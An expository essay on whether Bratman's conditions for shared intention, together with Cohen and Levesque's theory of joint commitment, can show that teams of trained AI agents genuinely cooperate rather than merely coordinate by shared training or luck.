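# Can Bratman's conditions for shared intention show that trained agents really cooperate?

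## Acting together and merely fitting together

People who paint a house together are acting together, while people who run for the same shelter when it starts to rain are merely fitting together, even if nobody collides and everybody gets there. Philosophers who study this difference call their subject shared agency. Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford University, explains acting together in terms of *shared intention*, a structure of linked individual intentions that coordinates the participants' actions, planning and bargaining towards a joint activity. The computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque developed a parallel account based on joint commitment, intended for robots as well as people. Machine-learning researchers have trained teams of artificial agents to play cooperative card games, cook in simulated kitchens and drive in simulated traffic, often with very high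 scores. These scores alone do not show whether the agents act together in the philosophers' sense or merely fit together.

### Walkers and drivers

The field's standard example comes from *Walking Together*, by the philosopher Margaret Gilbert (1990). A woman, Sue Jones, is out walking alone when a man in a black cloak begins to walk about a foot away from her. His being nearby does not mean they are walking together, and it may well disturb her. Gilbert then supposes that Sue recognises the man as Jack Smith and that each would like the other's company. Each now has the goal that they go on walking side by side. But this is still not enough for them to be walking together. Each may be unaware of what the other wants, since Sue looks worried and Jack has a reputation as a recluse.

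Gilbert's next step is to make the two goals common knowledge. A fact is *common knowledge* in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each know that their teacher will be late, though each may think that nobody else does. Once one of them says so aloud, each knows that the others know, and knows that they know that she knows. (Cohen and Levesque use the parallel notion of mutual belief.)

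For Gilbert, even matching goals that are openly known to both people are not enough for acting together. Suppose Jack draws ahead of Sue. If they are out on a walk together, Sue may call him back with some impatience, and both will understand that she is entitled to. If they only have such goals, she can predict that he will slow down because he wants her company, but she has no standing to complain if he doesn't.

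Bratman doubts that such entitlements are essential to acting together, but agrees that matching aims and common knowledge are not enough. In *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (2008), he adds a third person to Gilbert's walk. You and I are walking together down Fifth Avenue, and a Stranger walks alongside us at the same pace, without any of us colliding. Each of us may be doing what best serves our own aims, given what the others are doing, and all of this may be common knowledge. Yet only you and I are walking together. Discussing a later version of the case in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (2022), Bratman grants that pedestrians who avoid collisions on a crowded sidewalk show "complex forms of mutual responsiveness". So even skilful responsiveness does not distinguish acting together from merely fitting together.

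Driving shows the same contrast. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) observe in *On Acting Together* that nobody would call ordinary traffic teamwork, although the drivers act at the same time and the signs and rules of the road coordinate them. Drivers who decide to travel as a convoy are a team. They would not be a team if each only privately intended to keep to the route, since the first misunderstanding can break up the line. Cohen and Levesque (1991) opened *Teamwork* with the same two cases.

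John Searle's example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, is the hardest one for anyone who hopes to tell by watching whether agents are acting together. Picnickers scattered about a park run to a central shelter when rain begins. On another day, the same people make the same movements as dancers performing a piece set in that park. Only the dancers act together, but a film of the two events would show no difference. According to Searle, the difference is in what the participants intend. It might show in their behaviour if something went wrong, such as one runner falling.

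### Policies, shared reward and partners

A trained agent acts on a *policy*, a rule that maps what the agent has observed so far to its next action, or to a probability for each action open to it. The rule is usually a neural network. Researchers describe the team's task as a Markov game. At each time step the game is in some state, each agent sees all or part of that state, and all the agents act at once. Their joint action, together with chance, fixes the next state. In a fully cooperative game every agent also receives the same number, the *shared reward*. A team's expected return is

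J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where π is the set of the agents' policies, R is the reward for taking joint action aₜ in state sₜ, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Over many games, reinforcement learning adjusts the networks' weights so that J rises.

Agents trained on a shared reward do not necessarily share a goal. The training algorithm uses the reward to change the weights, but the finished policy may do well without representing the reward, the partner or the pair's success.

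In *self-play*, an agent trains and plays with copies of itself or with the partners it trained alongside. *Cross-play* pairs agents from separate training runs. For two runs A and B of a two-player game, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the cross-play score as

XP(A, B) = ½ [ J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂) ],

so that A's first player joins B's second player, and then the other way round. They read a large gap between self-play and cross-play as a sign that the agents rely on arbitrary conventions from their own training.

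A toy game in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) shows where the gap comes from. Two players each choose one of ten identical levers without talking, and they earn 1 point only if they choose the same one. A pair that trains together soon settles on a lever and earns 1 point every time. A player from another run has probably settled on a different lever, and two strangers who can't tell the levers apart can expect only 0.1 points. The same thing happens in Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and must share information through a limited number of hints. Hu and colleagues trained twelve models by the same self-play method. The models averaged 23.97 out of 25 with their training partners and 2.52 with one another.

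Agents built on language models differ from small reinforcement-learning policies, which usually learn one task from reward and output actions. A language model has already learned from a large body of text before it is given the task, takes its instructions in words, and can write out a plan or a message to a partner. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) studies a *coding agent*, which is a language model with frozen weights plus software that lets it edit files and run code. The model reads the rules of a game, writes a program to play it, tests the program in self-play and revises it, recording the reason for each revision in a ledger. The program then plays using only its own observations and a private memory. The written reasons belong to the model, and it is a further question whether anything like them guides the program's play.

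On one layout of Overcooked V2, a simulated kitchen, ordinary self-play agents score 172 with their training partners and 36 with agents from other training runs (cross-play). Programs written by GPT-6 Astra score 198 and 191 respectively. Some layouts require partners to form a convention during play, and Chirra and colleagues take their programs' success on these layouts as evidence that the programs adapt to each other. They also say that high cross-play scores are necessary but not sufficient for coordinating with unfamiliar partners. Such scores are even weaker evidence of a shared intention.

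### Three things "coincidental" can mean

Here, coordination is *coincidental* when joint success does not depend on any agent responding to, or aiming at, the others' part in a common goal. This covers quite different situations.

Fixed behaviours can fit together by luck. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, mention two people who separately plan a trip to Edinburgh and meet on the train. "We went to Edinburgh" is true of them, but they did not go together. In the lever game, about one in ten pairs of strangers will match by luck, and each person would have pulled the same lever whatever the other did. A policy that runs through a fixed sequence of actions and ignores its partner can also fit with that partner's behaviour, though the fit is not accidental if the two trained together.

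The two lever-pullers from a single run match every time because of a common cause, the training that tuned each to the other. Neither responds to its partner during the game, because they choose at the same moment. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) describes what self-play agents acquire as conventions in the philosopher David Lewis's sense, self-sustaining regularities that settle a coordination problem with several possible solutions. Agents trained together can also respond to each other during play, as they do in the card game Hanabi. One of Hu and colleagues' agents hints a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but an agent from another run reads the hint as "play your second". The hint works with the first agent's own training partner because that partner responds to it, and their joint training explains why the response is the right one.

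The only common cause that cross-play removes is the shared training run. Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, trains each agent with a partner for whom the game's interchangeable labels have been shuffled at random. If one of the ten levers gives a reward of 0.9 and the rest give 1, Other-Play agents all choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one they can distinguish from the others. Separately trained agents then match perfectly. They still do not respond to each other, but they share the learning rule and the game. Wolski and colleagues varied the code as well as the random seed. In the card game Yokai, they tested eleven implementations and found an average score of 4.85 when agents came from different implementations and 4.89 when they came from the same one. Every implementation used Other-Play, so the agents still had the learning rule and the game in common.

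The pedestrians are an example of strategic adjustment without a common aim. Each party responds to the others, and would act differently if they did, but only to serve its own ends. Gold and Sugden use the game Hawk-Dove, in which two players want the same resource. A hawk demands all of it and is ready to fight, while a dove offers to share and backs down if challenged. A hawk facing a dove gets 3 and the dove gets 0; two hawks get −5 each. If everyone knows that the first player nearly always plays hawk, the second does best to play dove, and the pair settles into a stable pattern that neither would call a joint project. Among trained agents, traffic is again an example. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) compared driving agents from five training runs and found that they did about as well with agents from other runs as with agents from their own. They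 can share a road with strangers, but drivers can do that without a common aim.

Bratman explicitly seeks conditions that go beyond "strategic interaction", and he uses the example of the stranger on Fifth Avenue to show that equilibrium plus common knowledge is not enough. Gold and Sugden doubt that his core conditions exclude Hawk-Dove. His account more easily excludes plans that fit together by luck. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Bratman requires each participant to intend that their plans mesh, because participants whose plans meshed only by accident would not be disposed to repair the mesh if it broke down.

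Coordination that comes from a common cause is harder to classify, because Bratman's account does not address it directly. A string quartet that has rehearsed for years owes much of its coordination to a shared history, and it is one of his favourite examples of acting together. In earlier work that Gold and Sugden report, however, he distinguishes shared cooperative activity from "pre-packaged cooperation", where people fix their roles in advance and then carry them out with no further interaction. Their planning may have been a shared cooperative activity, but the performance is not. Agents that train together and then carry out fixed routines are similar, except that an optimiser worked out their roles for them. Joint training therefore does not rule out acting together, but it does mean that a good fit between the agents' behaviour is no evidence of shared intention until somebody has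 shown what else is going on.

### What certifying would take

To *certify* a team is to show, from evidence about its agents, that conditions sufficient for shared intention hold. The word "sufficient" comes from Bratman, who calls his approach a "strategy of sufficiency" and leaves open whether other structures could also amount to shared intention. If his account is right, evidence that his conditions hold shows that the agents share an intention. Failing to find such evidence shows little, because the conditions may hold undetected or the agents may cooperate in a way the account does not describe.

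An assessor can therefore make two errors. The first is to pass a team that does not cooperate, for example by taking a score of 23.97 in Hanabi as proof of teamwork when the pair merely has well-matched habits. The second is to fail a team that does cooperate, which is easy to do when the team scores low with strangers. Two people who want to pull the same lever, each knowing that the other does too, will still miss nine times in ten if they have nothing to go on. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) makes a related point about two separately trained agents who must pick the same card without communicating. It suggests that they need some signal that a new partner can pick up on the spot, such as where the other is attending. Without one, they may fail for lack of information, and that failure would not show what they are aiming at.

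The difference matters to anyone whose agents will meet partners they did not train with. Hu and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars from rival firms, which have to deal with one another daily in situations they have not practised together. Their small experiment with people shows that a bot can score well with bots it did not train with and still do badly with people. A self-play Hanabi bot scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with bots that differed from it only in their random seed. Twenty members of a board game club then played one game each with it, averaging 9.15 and losing all their lives in 85% of games. With an Other-Play bot, the same people averaged 15.75 and lost all their lives in 45%.

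Those figures measure performance, and performing better does not make the Other-Play bot a cooperator in Bratman's sense. A deployer who can test an agent with every kind of partner it will meet may reasonably rely on performance alone. Most deployers cannot, and certifying shared intention appeals to them because an intention also guides behaviour in untested cases. In Bratman's example of two people travelling to Boston together, each is under rational pressure to help if the other struggles with the luggage, because the other's participation is part of what each intends. An agent whose habits merely fit its partner's may continue to the gate without helping. If a deployer certifies such an agent by mistake, its partner is left without help when something unplanned happens. Rejecting a cooperative agent by mistake is also harmful, because the deployer may discard a good partner or restrict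 it with unnecessary supervision.

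## Bratman's conditions for shared intention

Bratman builds shared intentions out of the intentions of individual people, so his account starts with one person making plans.

### Intentions as parts of plans

In one of Bratman's examples, someone, here called Ann, is planning to visit her sister in Boston next month. The plan requires some actions in the meantime, such as buying an airline ticket, and rules out others, such as buying a ticket to Paris instead. It also leaves many details open, such as how to get from the airport to her sister's house, because Ann can trust herself to settle them in time. Bratman thinks human plans are typically partial in this way, since people can't work out every detail in advance and often lack the information to do so.

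Intentions are the elements of such plans. In his 2008 paper, Bratman names four norms of rationality that apply to them. *Consistency* requires Ann's intentions to fit with one another and with her beliefs. *Agglomeration* requires that she could combine her separate intentions into one larger, consistent intention. *Means-end coherence* requires her to settle on the necessary steps in good time, so she fails to meet it if she has no ticket on the day of the flight. *Stability* means she should resist reopening a settled question without new information.

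Desires and beliefs both differ from intentions. Ann can want to be in Boston and in Paris on the same day without being irrational, and wanting to go to Boston doesn't by itself put her under pressure to look up flights. In one of Bratman's examples, a socially awkward person believes that he will offend somebody at a party. He doesn't have to work out how to do it, and if he thinks of a way to avoid giving offence, he can take it and change his prediction. If he intended to offend someone, his intention would count against that option.

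According to *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020), a paper on the logic of intention, most philosophers before the 1980s thought they could reduce intentions to beliefs and desires, and Bratman argued in his 1987 book that they could not. The paper also gives a computational reason for keeping intentions stable. Dropping one intention may mean revising a whole plan, and an agent with little time to compute does better to keep a workable plan than to solve the problem again at every step. The paper turns the consistency norm into a procedure for an imaginary household robot that intends to buy food and then cleaning equipment. When the robot learns that it can buy either but not both, it goes through its intentions in order of time and keeps each one that is still possible alongside those already kept, so it keeps the intention to buy food and drops the one to buy cleaning equipment.

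A *planning agent* is an agent whose partial plans persist, rule out conflicting options and require further steps. Bratman stresses that many agents pursue goals without being planning agents. For example, an agent might choose whichever action looks best at each moment, with no earlier plan to constrain its choice. Planning is also not enough for acting together, since some creatures may plan their own activities and deal skilfully with others but be unable to share an intention. In his Routledge Lecture, Bratman (2014) points to the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work on great apes for a possible example.

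### What a shared intention does

Bratman explains individual intention by asking what it does for the person who has it. He takes the same approach to shared intention, whose roles are to coordinate action and planning and to frame bargaining and deliberation. The course notes *Bratman on Shared Intentional Action* illustrate these roles with two people who intend to cook dinner together. Their shared intention coordinates their planning, so that they bring complementary ingredients and tools, and their actions, so that they prepare the ingredients in the right order. It also frames their bargaining, because even if they disagree about what to cook, they both assume they will cook it together.

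A shared intention can do this only if the participants' plans are jointly possible, which Bratman calls social consistency, and together provide the necessary means in time, which he calls social means-end coherence. If two travellers each leave the tickets to the other, neither may have made an obvious planning mistake, but together they have no way to get to Boston. The 2014 lecture adds that although the participants' plans must satisfy these social norms, the participants perhaps need not follow them as norms.

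Bratman then looks for linked attitudes in individuals that would play these roles if each person simply followed the norms of individual planning. Such a set of attitudes would be a shared intention, or at least one important kind. He therefore needs neither Searle's special attitude of "we-intention" nor the joint commitment that Gilbert treats as basic. He also doubts that the group itself usually has the intention. He argues in the 2008 paper that a subject that intends something must also have a fairly coherent set of other attitudes, and people who act together briefly may share very few.

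### How the list of conditions changed

Bratman has published several versions of his conditions, which do not all define the same thing. His 1992 paper "Shared Cooperative Activity" is about an activity. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, summarises its three defining features as mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity and commitment to mutual support. Bratman then asks which attitudes would produce an activity with those features. Each participant must intend the joint activity, described in terms that don't already imply cooperation, and must intend it to proceed through sub-plans that mesh. The participants must have common knowledge of these intentions. Bratman also requires "minimal cooperative stability", meaning that each participant would help the other in at least some circumstances where help mattered.

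"Shared Intention", published in 1993, is about the state of mind behind such activities. *Bratman on Shared Intentional Action* quotes its conditions. Put in terms of Ann and a fellow traveller, Ben, who share an intention to do J, they are:

1. Ann intends that they J, and Ben intends that they J.
2. Each intends that they J because of, and in accordance with, both of those intentions and meshing sub-plans.
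3. Ann and Ben have common knowledge of conditions 1 and 2.

This list does not include mutual responsiveness or mutual support. An activity exists only while people are carrying it out, but Ann and Ben can share an intention in March to travel in April, before either has done anything the other could respond to.

From 1997 onwards, Bratman added that the two intentions depend on each other to persist. His 2014 book, *Shared Agency*, gives a longer list. *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality* (Ludwig, 2015) sets this list out as four conditions for shared intention and a fifth for acting on it. First, each participant intends that they do J, the joint activity, by way of both their intentions, mutual responsiveness and meshing sub-plans. Second, each believes that they will succeed in this way if their intentions last, and that each intention depends on the other to last. Third, the intentions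 do depend on each other in this way. Fourth, all of this is common knowledge. Fifth, to be acted on, the shared intention must lead to J through mutual responsiveness that tracks J and is open to both.

Responsiveness is therefore part of both what each person intends and how the activity actually unfolds. Someone who watches Ann and Ben adjust to each other at the airport has direct evidence of how the trip is unfolding, but this does not establish whether either of them intended it to unfold that way.

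Bratman's account is often summarized as mutual responsiveness, common knowledge and meshing sub-plans. He uses all three ideas, but responsiveness comes from his 1992 description of an activity, while the other two come from his conditions on the participants' attitudes. The summary also omits the most important element, each person's intention that they J. Without that intention, the account would include people Bratman wants to exclude, such as pedestrians on a crowded sidewalk, whose plans can all succeed and who may all know it.

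*Acting with AI* (Yao 2026), a paper on legal liability for harm done by AI agents, is a recent example of this mixing. It credits the 1992 paper with five conditions: shared we-intention, interlocking sub-plans, mutual responsiveness, commitment to persistence and common knowledge. But "we-intention" is Searle's term for an attitude that Bratman does not use. "Interlocking sub-plans" merges intentions that refer to each other with plans that can both succeed. Persistence comes from the later work, and mutual support, one of the original three features, is missing. The mixture may be harmless for Yao's purpose of helping courts find where a person and an AI system diverged. But anyone testing whether agents meet Bratman's conditions could get a different answer depending on the list they used.

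### The five building blocks

In Bratman's 2022 version there are five building blocks, which he explains through two people who share an intention to travel together to Boston.

First, Ann and Ben must each intend that they travel together to Boston. "Travel together" is deliberately broad enough here to cover two strangers on the same plane. If it meant cooperative travel, Bratman would be explaining shared intention in terms of itself. The condition still excludes an Ann who intends only to fly to Boston herself and expects Ben to be on the plane. If Ben's booking fell through, she could correct her prediction and fly, whereas an Ann who intends that they both travel would have to treat it as a problem for her own plan.

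Some readers, including Hoffman, doubt that anyone can intend what another person does, though Hoffman allows that the disagreement may only be about phrasing. Ann can intend *to* pack her own bag, but whether Ben boards the plane seems to be up to Ben. Bratman agrees that she can't intend to do Ben's part for him. He thinks she can still intend *that* they travel, provided she can reasonably expect her intention to help bring the trip about. He thinks she can expect this because of how her intention affects Ben's.

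Ann could intend that she and Ben travel to Boston by throwing him into the boot of her car, with no interest in what he wants. She could still say that they are going to Boston together, in what Bratman calls the "mafia sense". To exclude such cases, Bratman requires *interlocking intentions*, which means that each must intend that they travel partly by way of the other's own intention that they do. In the 2008 paper, two people each plan to force the other to go for a walk by twisting the other's arm. Both intend that they walk, but they share no intention to walk together.

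Ben's intention has to be part of what Ann intends. It isn't enough for her to *believe* that he will travel because he intends to, since she might believe this and accept it only because she isn't strong enough to force him into the boot. Ludwig describes a case that involves no force. Four people live around a courtyard, and each knows that the other three practise the national anthem at six o'clock with their windows open. None of them knows that the others know this. Each intends that they all sing the anthem together, and plans to bring this about by joining in at six. They end up singing together, but not intentionally together, because nobody's plan treats the others as sharing the intention to sing together.

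People with interlocking intentions can still trick each other. In an example adapted from Bratman, Ben intends to drive to Boston with Ann. Ann is happy for his intention to go to help get them there, but she prefers the train and plans to trick him into taking it. Bratman therefore requires each to intend that they travel by way of *meshing sub-plans*, which are individual plans for the trip that can all succeed together. The plans need not mesh yet. Ann and Ben can share an intention to go to Boston while she favours the train and he favours the car, as long as each intends that their plans will mesh. That intention gives both a reason to bargain over how to travel.

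The same building block requires each to intend that they travel by way of *mutual responsiveness*, adjusting to each other in ways that help them get to Boston together. Bratman contrasts this with two soldiers fighting to the death. Each watches the other closely and reacts to every move, but neither is trying to advance anything they are doing together.

The next requirement is *persistence interdependence*. Other things equal, Ann's intention that they travel lasts if and only if Ben's does, and his depends on hers in the same way. This excludes a traveller who would go on intending the joint trip whatever the other decided. In the 2014 lecture, Bratman gives three possible grounds for the dependence. One is desirability, as with Romeo and Juliet, if neither would want the joint activity without the other's commitment to it. Another is feasibility, as when two people can move a piano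 only if both take part. The third is obligation, for instance after an exchange of assurances. Any one of these is enough, so a promise can support a shared intention but isn't essential to it. Bratman doesn't require the two intentions to depend on each other in order to *start*, because that would make it puzzling how either could begin.

Bratman uses this interdependence to answer the doubt about whether one person can intend what another does. Suppose Ann and Ben both know that they each intend the trip, that each will keep intending it as long as the other does, and that they will go if and only if both intend to. By keeping her intention, Ann helps sustain Ben's, and the two intentions together lead to the trip. She can therefore be fairly confident that if she keeps intending that they travel, they will. Ben can reason the same way about Ann, and each still decides for themselves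 what to intend.

Finally, all this must be largely out in the open. In the 2022 version, each person must be able to know about the other building blocks from evidence, which is less demanding than actually working through an endless series of thoughts about what the other knows. This requirement excludes a couple who have the right intentions but no way of telling that they do. They could not choose together between the car and the train, because neither could assume there was a joint trip to plan. Openness also supports the interdependence, since Ann's intention can hardly depend on Ben's in the right way if she cannot find out what his is.

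### How planning produces help

The five building blocks do not include a commitment to help. In the 2008 paper, Bratman listed a disposition to help among the elements of shared intention, but he already derived it from the others. The 2022 version leaves it off the list and relies on the derivation.

Suppose Ben is the traveller who struggles with the luggage. His getting onto the plane is part of Ann's end, so means-end coherence requires her to help him, just as it required her to buy her own ticket. This holds even if she isn't fond of Ben and doesn't accept a separate rule about helping fellow travellers. Consistency also rules out choices that would stop Ben from playing his part, such as taking the last seat on a flight they both need.

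Coordination follows in the same way. As Ann fills in her partial plan, she has to choose steps that fit with Ben's, because a clash would defeat her own intention that their plans mesh. The same is true of Ben. If both choose this way, their plans come to satisfy social consistency and social means-end coherence, even though each follows only the norms of individual planning.

The derivation allows some exceptions. Bratman accepts that Ann could have the relevant intentions without any disposition to help if she is sure that Ben will manage and finds any help she could give too burdensome. He treats this as a weakened case and says that a typical shared intention brings at least a minimal willingness to help when help is needed and isn't too burdensome.

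More seriously, the argument applies only to planning agents. An agent could represent "we travel by way of your intention" and still do nothing about the luggage if it were not disposed to seek means to its ends. A human planner who knowingly let Ben struggle would, other things equal, be irrational by her own standards. Gilbert would hold that she had also wronged him, but Bratman considers that a separate question.

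Ann and Ben don't need the same reason for going. In another example from the 2014 lecture, two people paint a house together, one because he can't stand the colour and the other because he can't stand the mildew. They still share an intention, since each intends that they paint and the same planning pressures apply to both.

### A strategy of sufficiency

Bratman now offers his conditions as sufficient, but not necessary, for shared intention among people who plan as they should. According to *Bratman on Shared Intentional Action*, the 1992 paper presented them as both necessary and sufficient. He dropped the claim that they were necessary in 1997, noting that shared intention might be "multiply realizable", meaning that more than one kind of structure could amount to it. His main purpose is to show that acting together can arise from ordinary individual planning, and one structure that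 works is enough for that. Since the conditions aren't necessary, finding that Ann's intention doesn't depend on Ben's wouldn't show that they share no intention.

Ludwig, who agrees with Bratman on the main points, gives cases in which people seem to act together without meeting all the conditions. Members of a group with a lot at stake may each form the right interlocking intentions while doubting that they will succeed and that anyone's resolve depends on anyone else's. They may be right that it doesn't. If their intentions last and the plan succeeds, Ludwig thinks they have acted together intentionally, without the beliefs, the interdependence or the common knowledge. He concludes that these three conditions are not part of what makes an intention shared. Adding them leaves the list sufficient, but so would adding an irrelevant condition, such as that everybody wears an orange hat. He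 grants that the three conditions do help to keep the intentions stable.

People can also cooperate without mutual responsiveness. Ludwig imagines a team of saboteurs ordered not to contact one another during the mission, for fear of discovery. People may not even need meshing sub-plans. In another of his cases, Sue and Jake agree to paint a house by starting on opposite sides and working clockwise, but they misunderstand each other and Jake starts further round than Sue expects. Each paints until reaching the place where the other began. Their plans didn't quite fit, but they still painted the house together. An assessor who treated Bratman's conditions as a checklist would fail the saboteurs and, on a strict reading of mesh, the painters too.

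People may also meet the conditions without being able to state them. Few travellers think that they intend a trip "by way of meshing sub-plans". Bratman replies that their conscious thought may be no more than "we're doing this together", with the rest tacit. Their dispositions justify attributing the fuller content to them. For example, Ann keeps track of what Ben is trying to do, adjusts when his plans change, and has what Bratman calls an "oh darn it!" reaction when she realises that she has got in his way. Seeing how she responds when his plans change would therefore be a better guide to her intentions than asking her to state them.

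Bratman also allows that quite different psychological mechanisms might serve the functions that the building blocks serve in his model. The blocks are still useful then, because they specify those functions. An assessor who finds no interlocking intentions in a pair of agents therefore has to look for anything else that coordinates their plans and actions towards the joint activity. Finding nothing would be much stronger evidence against shared intention than the absence of any one building block. A single failure of coordination would not be enough, though, since shared intentions can fail just as individual ones do.

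Even for human beings, Bratman argues only that planning is the best explanation of how they manage to act together, and he accepts that further evidence could overturn this conclusion. Showing that his construction would be enough for acting together doesn't show that people actually use it.

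## Cohen and Levesque's account of joint commitment

Suppose Ann privately learns that the trip to Boston has become impossible. Bratman's conditions don't directly settle whether she must tell Ben before she turns to something else. She must tell him under the account that Levesque and colleagues published in 1990 and that Cohen and Levesque developed in "Teamwork". This duty follows from the account's definition of a joint commitment.

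### One agent's persistent goal

The account uses a formal logic. BEL(x, p) means that agent x believes p, and GOAL(x, p) means that x has p as a goal. An agent's goals must be consistent with each other and with its beliefs, so nobody can keep as a goal something they believe will never happen. A *persistent goal* is one that the agent keeps until it has a suitable reason to drop it:

PGOAL(x, p, q) = BEL(x, not p) and GOAL(x, eventually p) and (GOAL(x, eventually p) UNTIL [BEL(x, p) or BEL(x, never p) or BEL(x, not q)])

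In words, x believes that p is not yet true, wants it to become true, and keeps wanting this until x believes that p is true, that p never will be, or that q is false. Here q is x's reason for having the goal. For example, Ann may be committed to buying a ticket only as long as she wants to go to Boston. If there is no q, only the belief that p is true or never will be can end the commitment, and Levesque and colleagues call such an agent "fanatically" committed.

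To *intend* an action is to have a persistent goal of having done it while believing throughout that one was doing it. So someone who does the action by accident has not carried out an intention.

### A convoy without a joint commitment

Levesque and colleagues next consider whether individual intentions are enough to keep a convoy together. In their example, Ann drives ahead and Ben follows until he knows his way home. Each intends to do their part as long as the other does, and they mutually believe this.

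Suppose Ann realises that she doesn't know where Ben lives. She has to give up her intention to lead him, and nothing in their arrangement stops her from speeding away. If Ben instead recognises the road, he has what he wanted and may pull over to enjoy the scenery, whatever Ann thinks.

The convoy can break up even if neither learns anything of the kind and both are considerate. When Ann makes a turn, Ben may wrongly conclude that she can no longer lead him and make other plans. If Ben stops with engine trouble, Ann may assume that he now knows the way and drive on. Even if she would stop for him, he may be afraid to pull over if he doesn't know that. These doubts can continue at deeper and deeper levels.

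### From mutual belief to weak goals

An obvious repair is to treat the pair as a single agent and replace belief with mutual belief. Let MB(p) mean that Ann and Ben mutually believe p, and let MG(p) mean that they mutually believe that each has p as a goal. The first attempt at a joint commitment is then:

MB(not p) and MG(p) and (MG(p) UNTIL [MB(p) or MB(never p) or MB(not q)])

This works only if neither of them can learn the outcome alone. If Ann privately comes to believe that p is impossible, she must drop it as a goal. She knows that she has dropped it, so MG(p) is now false. But the definition requires MG(p) to last until they mutually believe that p is achieved, impossible or irrelevant, and Ben has heard nothing. By this definition, therefore, they never had a joint commitment, even before Ann's discovery. Levesque and colleagues credit the computer scientist Henry Kautz with noticing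 the problem.

Letting the commitment end whenever mutual belief ends would not help, because any uncertainty about the other person could then dissolve it, as in the failed convoy. The difficulty arises because a single agent who discovers that a goal is impossible knows enough to give it up, but when one member of a team discovers this, the others may not know enough, so somebody has to tell them.

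Levesque and colleagues therefore define a *weak goal*:

WG(x, p) = [not BEL(x, p) and GOAL(x, eventually p)] or [BEL(x, p) and GOAL(x, eventually MB(p))] or [BEL(x, never p) and GOAL(x, eventually MB(never p))]

A member with a weak goal either still wants p, believes that p is true and wants the team to mutually believe it, or believes that p is impossible and wants the team to mutually believe that. The 1990 definition has no clause for a member who finds that q, the reason for the goal, no longer holds. Smith and Cohen's *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language* includes one, so a member who finds the goal irrelevant also has to make this known.

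The *joint persistent goal* differs from the first attempt only in what has to last:

JPG(p, q) = MB(not p) and MG(p) and (WMG(p) UNTIL [MB(p) or MB(never p) or MB(not q)])

WMG(p) means that Ann and Ben mutually believe that each has p as a weak goal. They start by mutually believing that p is not yet true and that both want it. From then on, each can count on the other either to want p or to be trying to tell them that p has been achieved or is impossible.

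### What follows for the members

Levesque and colleagues prove that a joint persistent goal implies an individual one for each member. Suppose Ann and Ben have a joint persistent goal that p, and Ann later believes neither that p is true nor that it is impossible. She and Ben then have no mutual belief that p is true or impossible, so her weak goal must still be in force. The parts of the weak goal about informing Ben don't apply, because she has nothing to report, so she must still want p. Levesque and colleagues take this to answer Searle's puzzle about where individual intentions come from if a joint intention is more than a collection of them.

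They also prove that a private discovery creates a new commitment. If Ann comes to believe that p has been achieved or is impossible, and doesn't change her mind, she has a persistent goal of making this mutually believed. Strictly speaking, the joint persistent goal ends at that point, because she no longer has p as a goal. But the weak goals have to last until there is mutual belief, so her duty to inform Ben remains.

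In the convoy, p is that Ann leads and Ben follows until Ben knows his way home. Once Ben knows the way, p is achieved and he no longer has to follow, but he can't drive off yet because he is now committed to making it mutually believed that he knows the way, for example by signalling. Until he signals, Ann can assume that he is still behind her. If she makes an unexpected turn, Ben isn't free to make other plans merely because he suspects that she has given up. His own commitment lasts until he knows that the goal is achieved or impossible.

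Levesque and colleagues argue that Ben should keep going despite such suspicions, because Ann is committed to telling him if he is wasting his time, and because the joint project would collapse if everyone left at the first doubt. They compare this to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player's safest choice leads to a result that neither wants. Cohen and Levesque say that joint commitment, in return for some overhead, lets agents share work in a way that can survive certain failures and misunderstandings.

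Partners have a *joint intention* when they have a joint persistent goal of having done an action together while mutually believing throughout that they were doing it. This gives them a reason to say "ready" at the start and "uh-huh" along the way. Levesque, in *Task-Oriented Dialogues As A Consequence Of Joint Activity*, uses joint intention to explain why people working on a task so often confirm, elaborate and ask for clarification. If Ann and Ben jointly intend to lift a piano, that does not give each of them a separate intention to lift one end. If Ben learns that Ann can't lift her end, he may refuse to lift his, even though he still could.

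### The duty to inform as a test

The account predicts that a committed member who finds that the goal is achieved, impossible or irrelevant will tell the others before leaving, and an outsider can check whether this happens. If the message doesn't get through, the member will try again, because a message nobody receives creates no mutual belief. Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* describes a military simulation in which a software helicopter commander broke off an engagement and flew home without telling its company, which stayed at the battle position.

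Silence doesn't always count against commitment, though. Pynadath and Tambe (2011) point out in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* that if every member can see that the goal has been reached, and all know that everyone can see it, they have mutual belief without any message. A test therefore has to let one member learn the outcome while the others don't know it.

Sending a message can also be costly, and Pynadath and Tambe object that the theory ignores this cost. They model a team whose members share one reward and have no private goals. When one agent learns that the goal has been achieved, the value of announcing it is:

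Δ = E[total reward if it announces] − E[total reward if it stays silent]

With the rest of the team's behaviour held fixed, the agent should announce when Δ is at least zero, which is roughly when its teammates' wasted work would reduce the reward more than sending the message would. An agent trained only to maximise shared reward might therefore learn to report success without having any joint commitment. If sending a message reduces the reward a lot, an agent that cares about the team may reasonably stay silent. Reports are better evidence of joint commitment when they lower the team's reward overall, because the 1990 definition still requires them and reward maximisation does not. Even then, an agent with a fixed habit of announcing would send the same reports.

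Levesque and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that an agent that comes to believe a goal is impossible never changes its mind, and that a team can always reach correct mutual belief. They suggest that q could release the members from the commitment, for example by making it depend on a deadline. But the members still need to mutually believe that the deadline has passed. Unreliable communication can prevent mutual belief, and *Joint Behavior and Common Belief* (2023) argues that agents can act jointly without full common belief.

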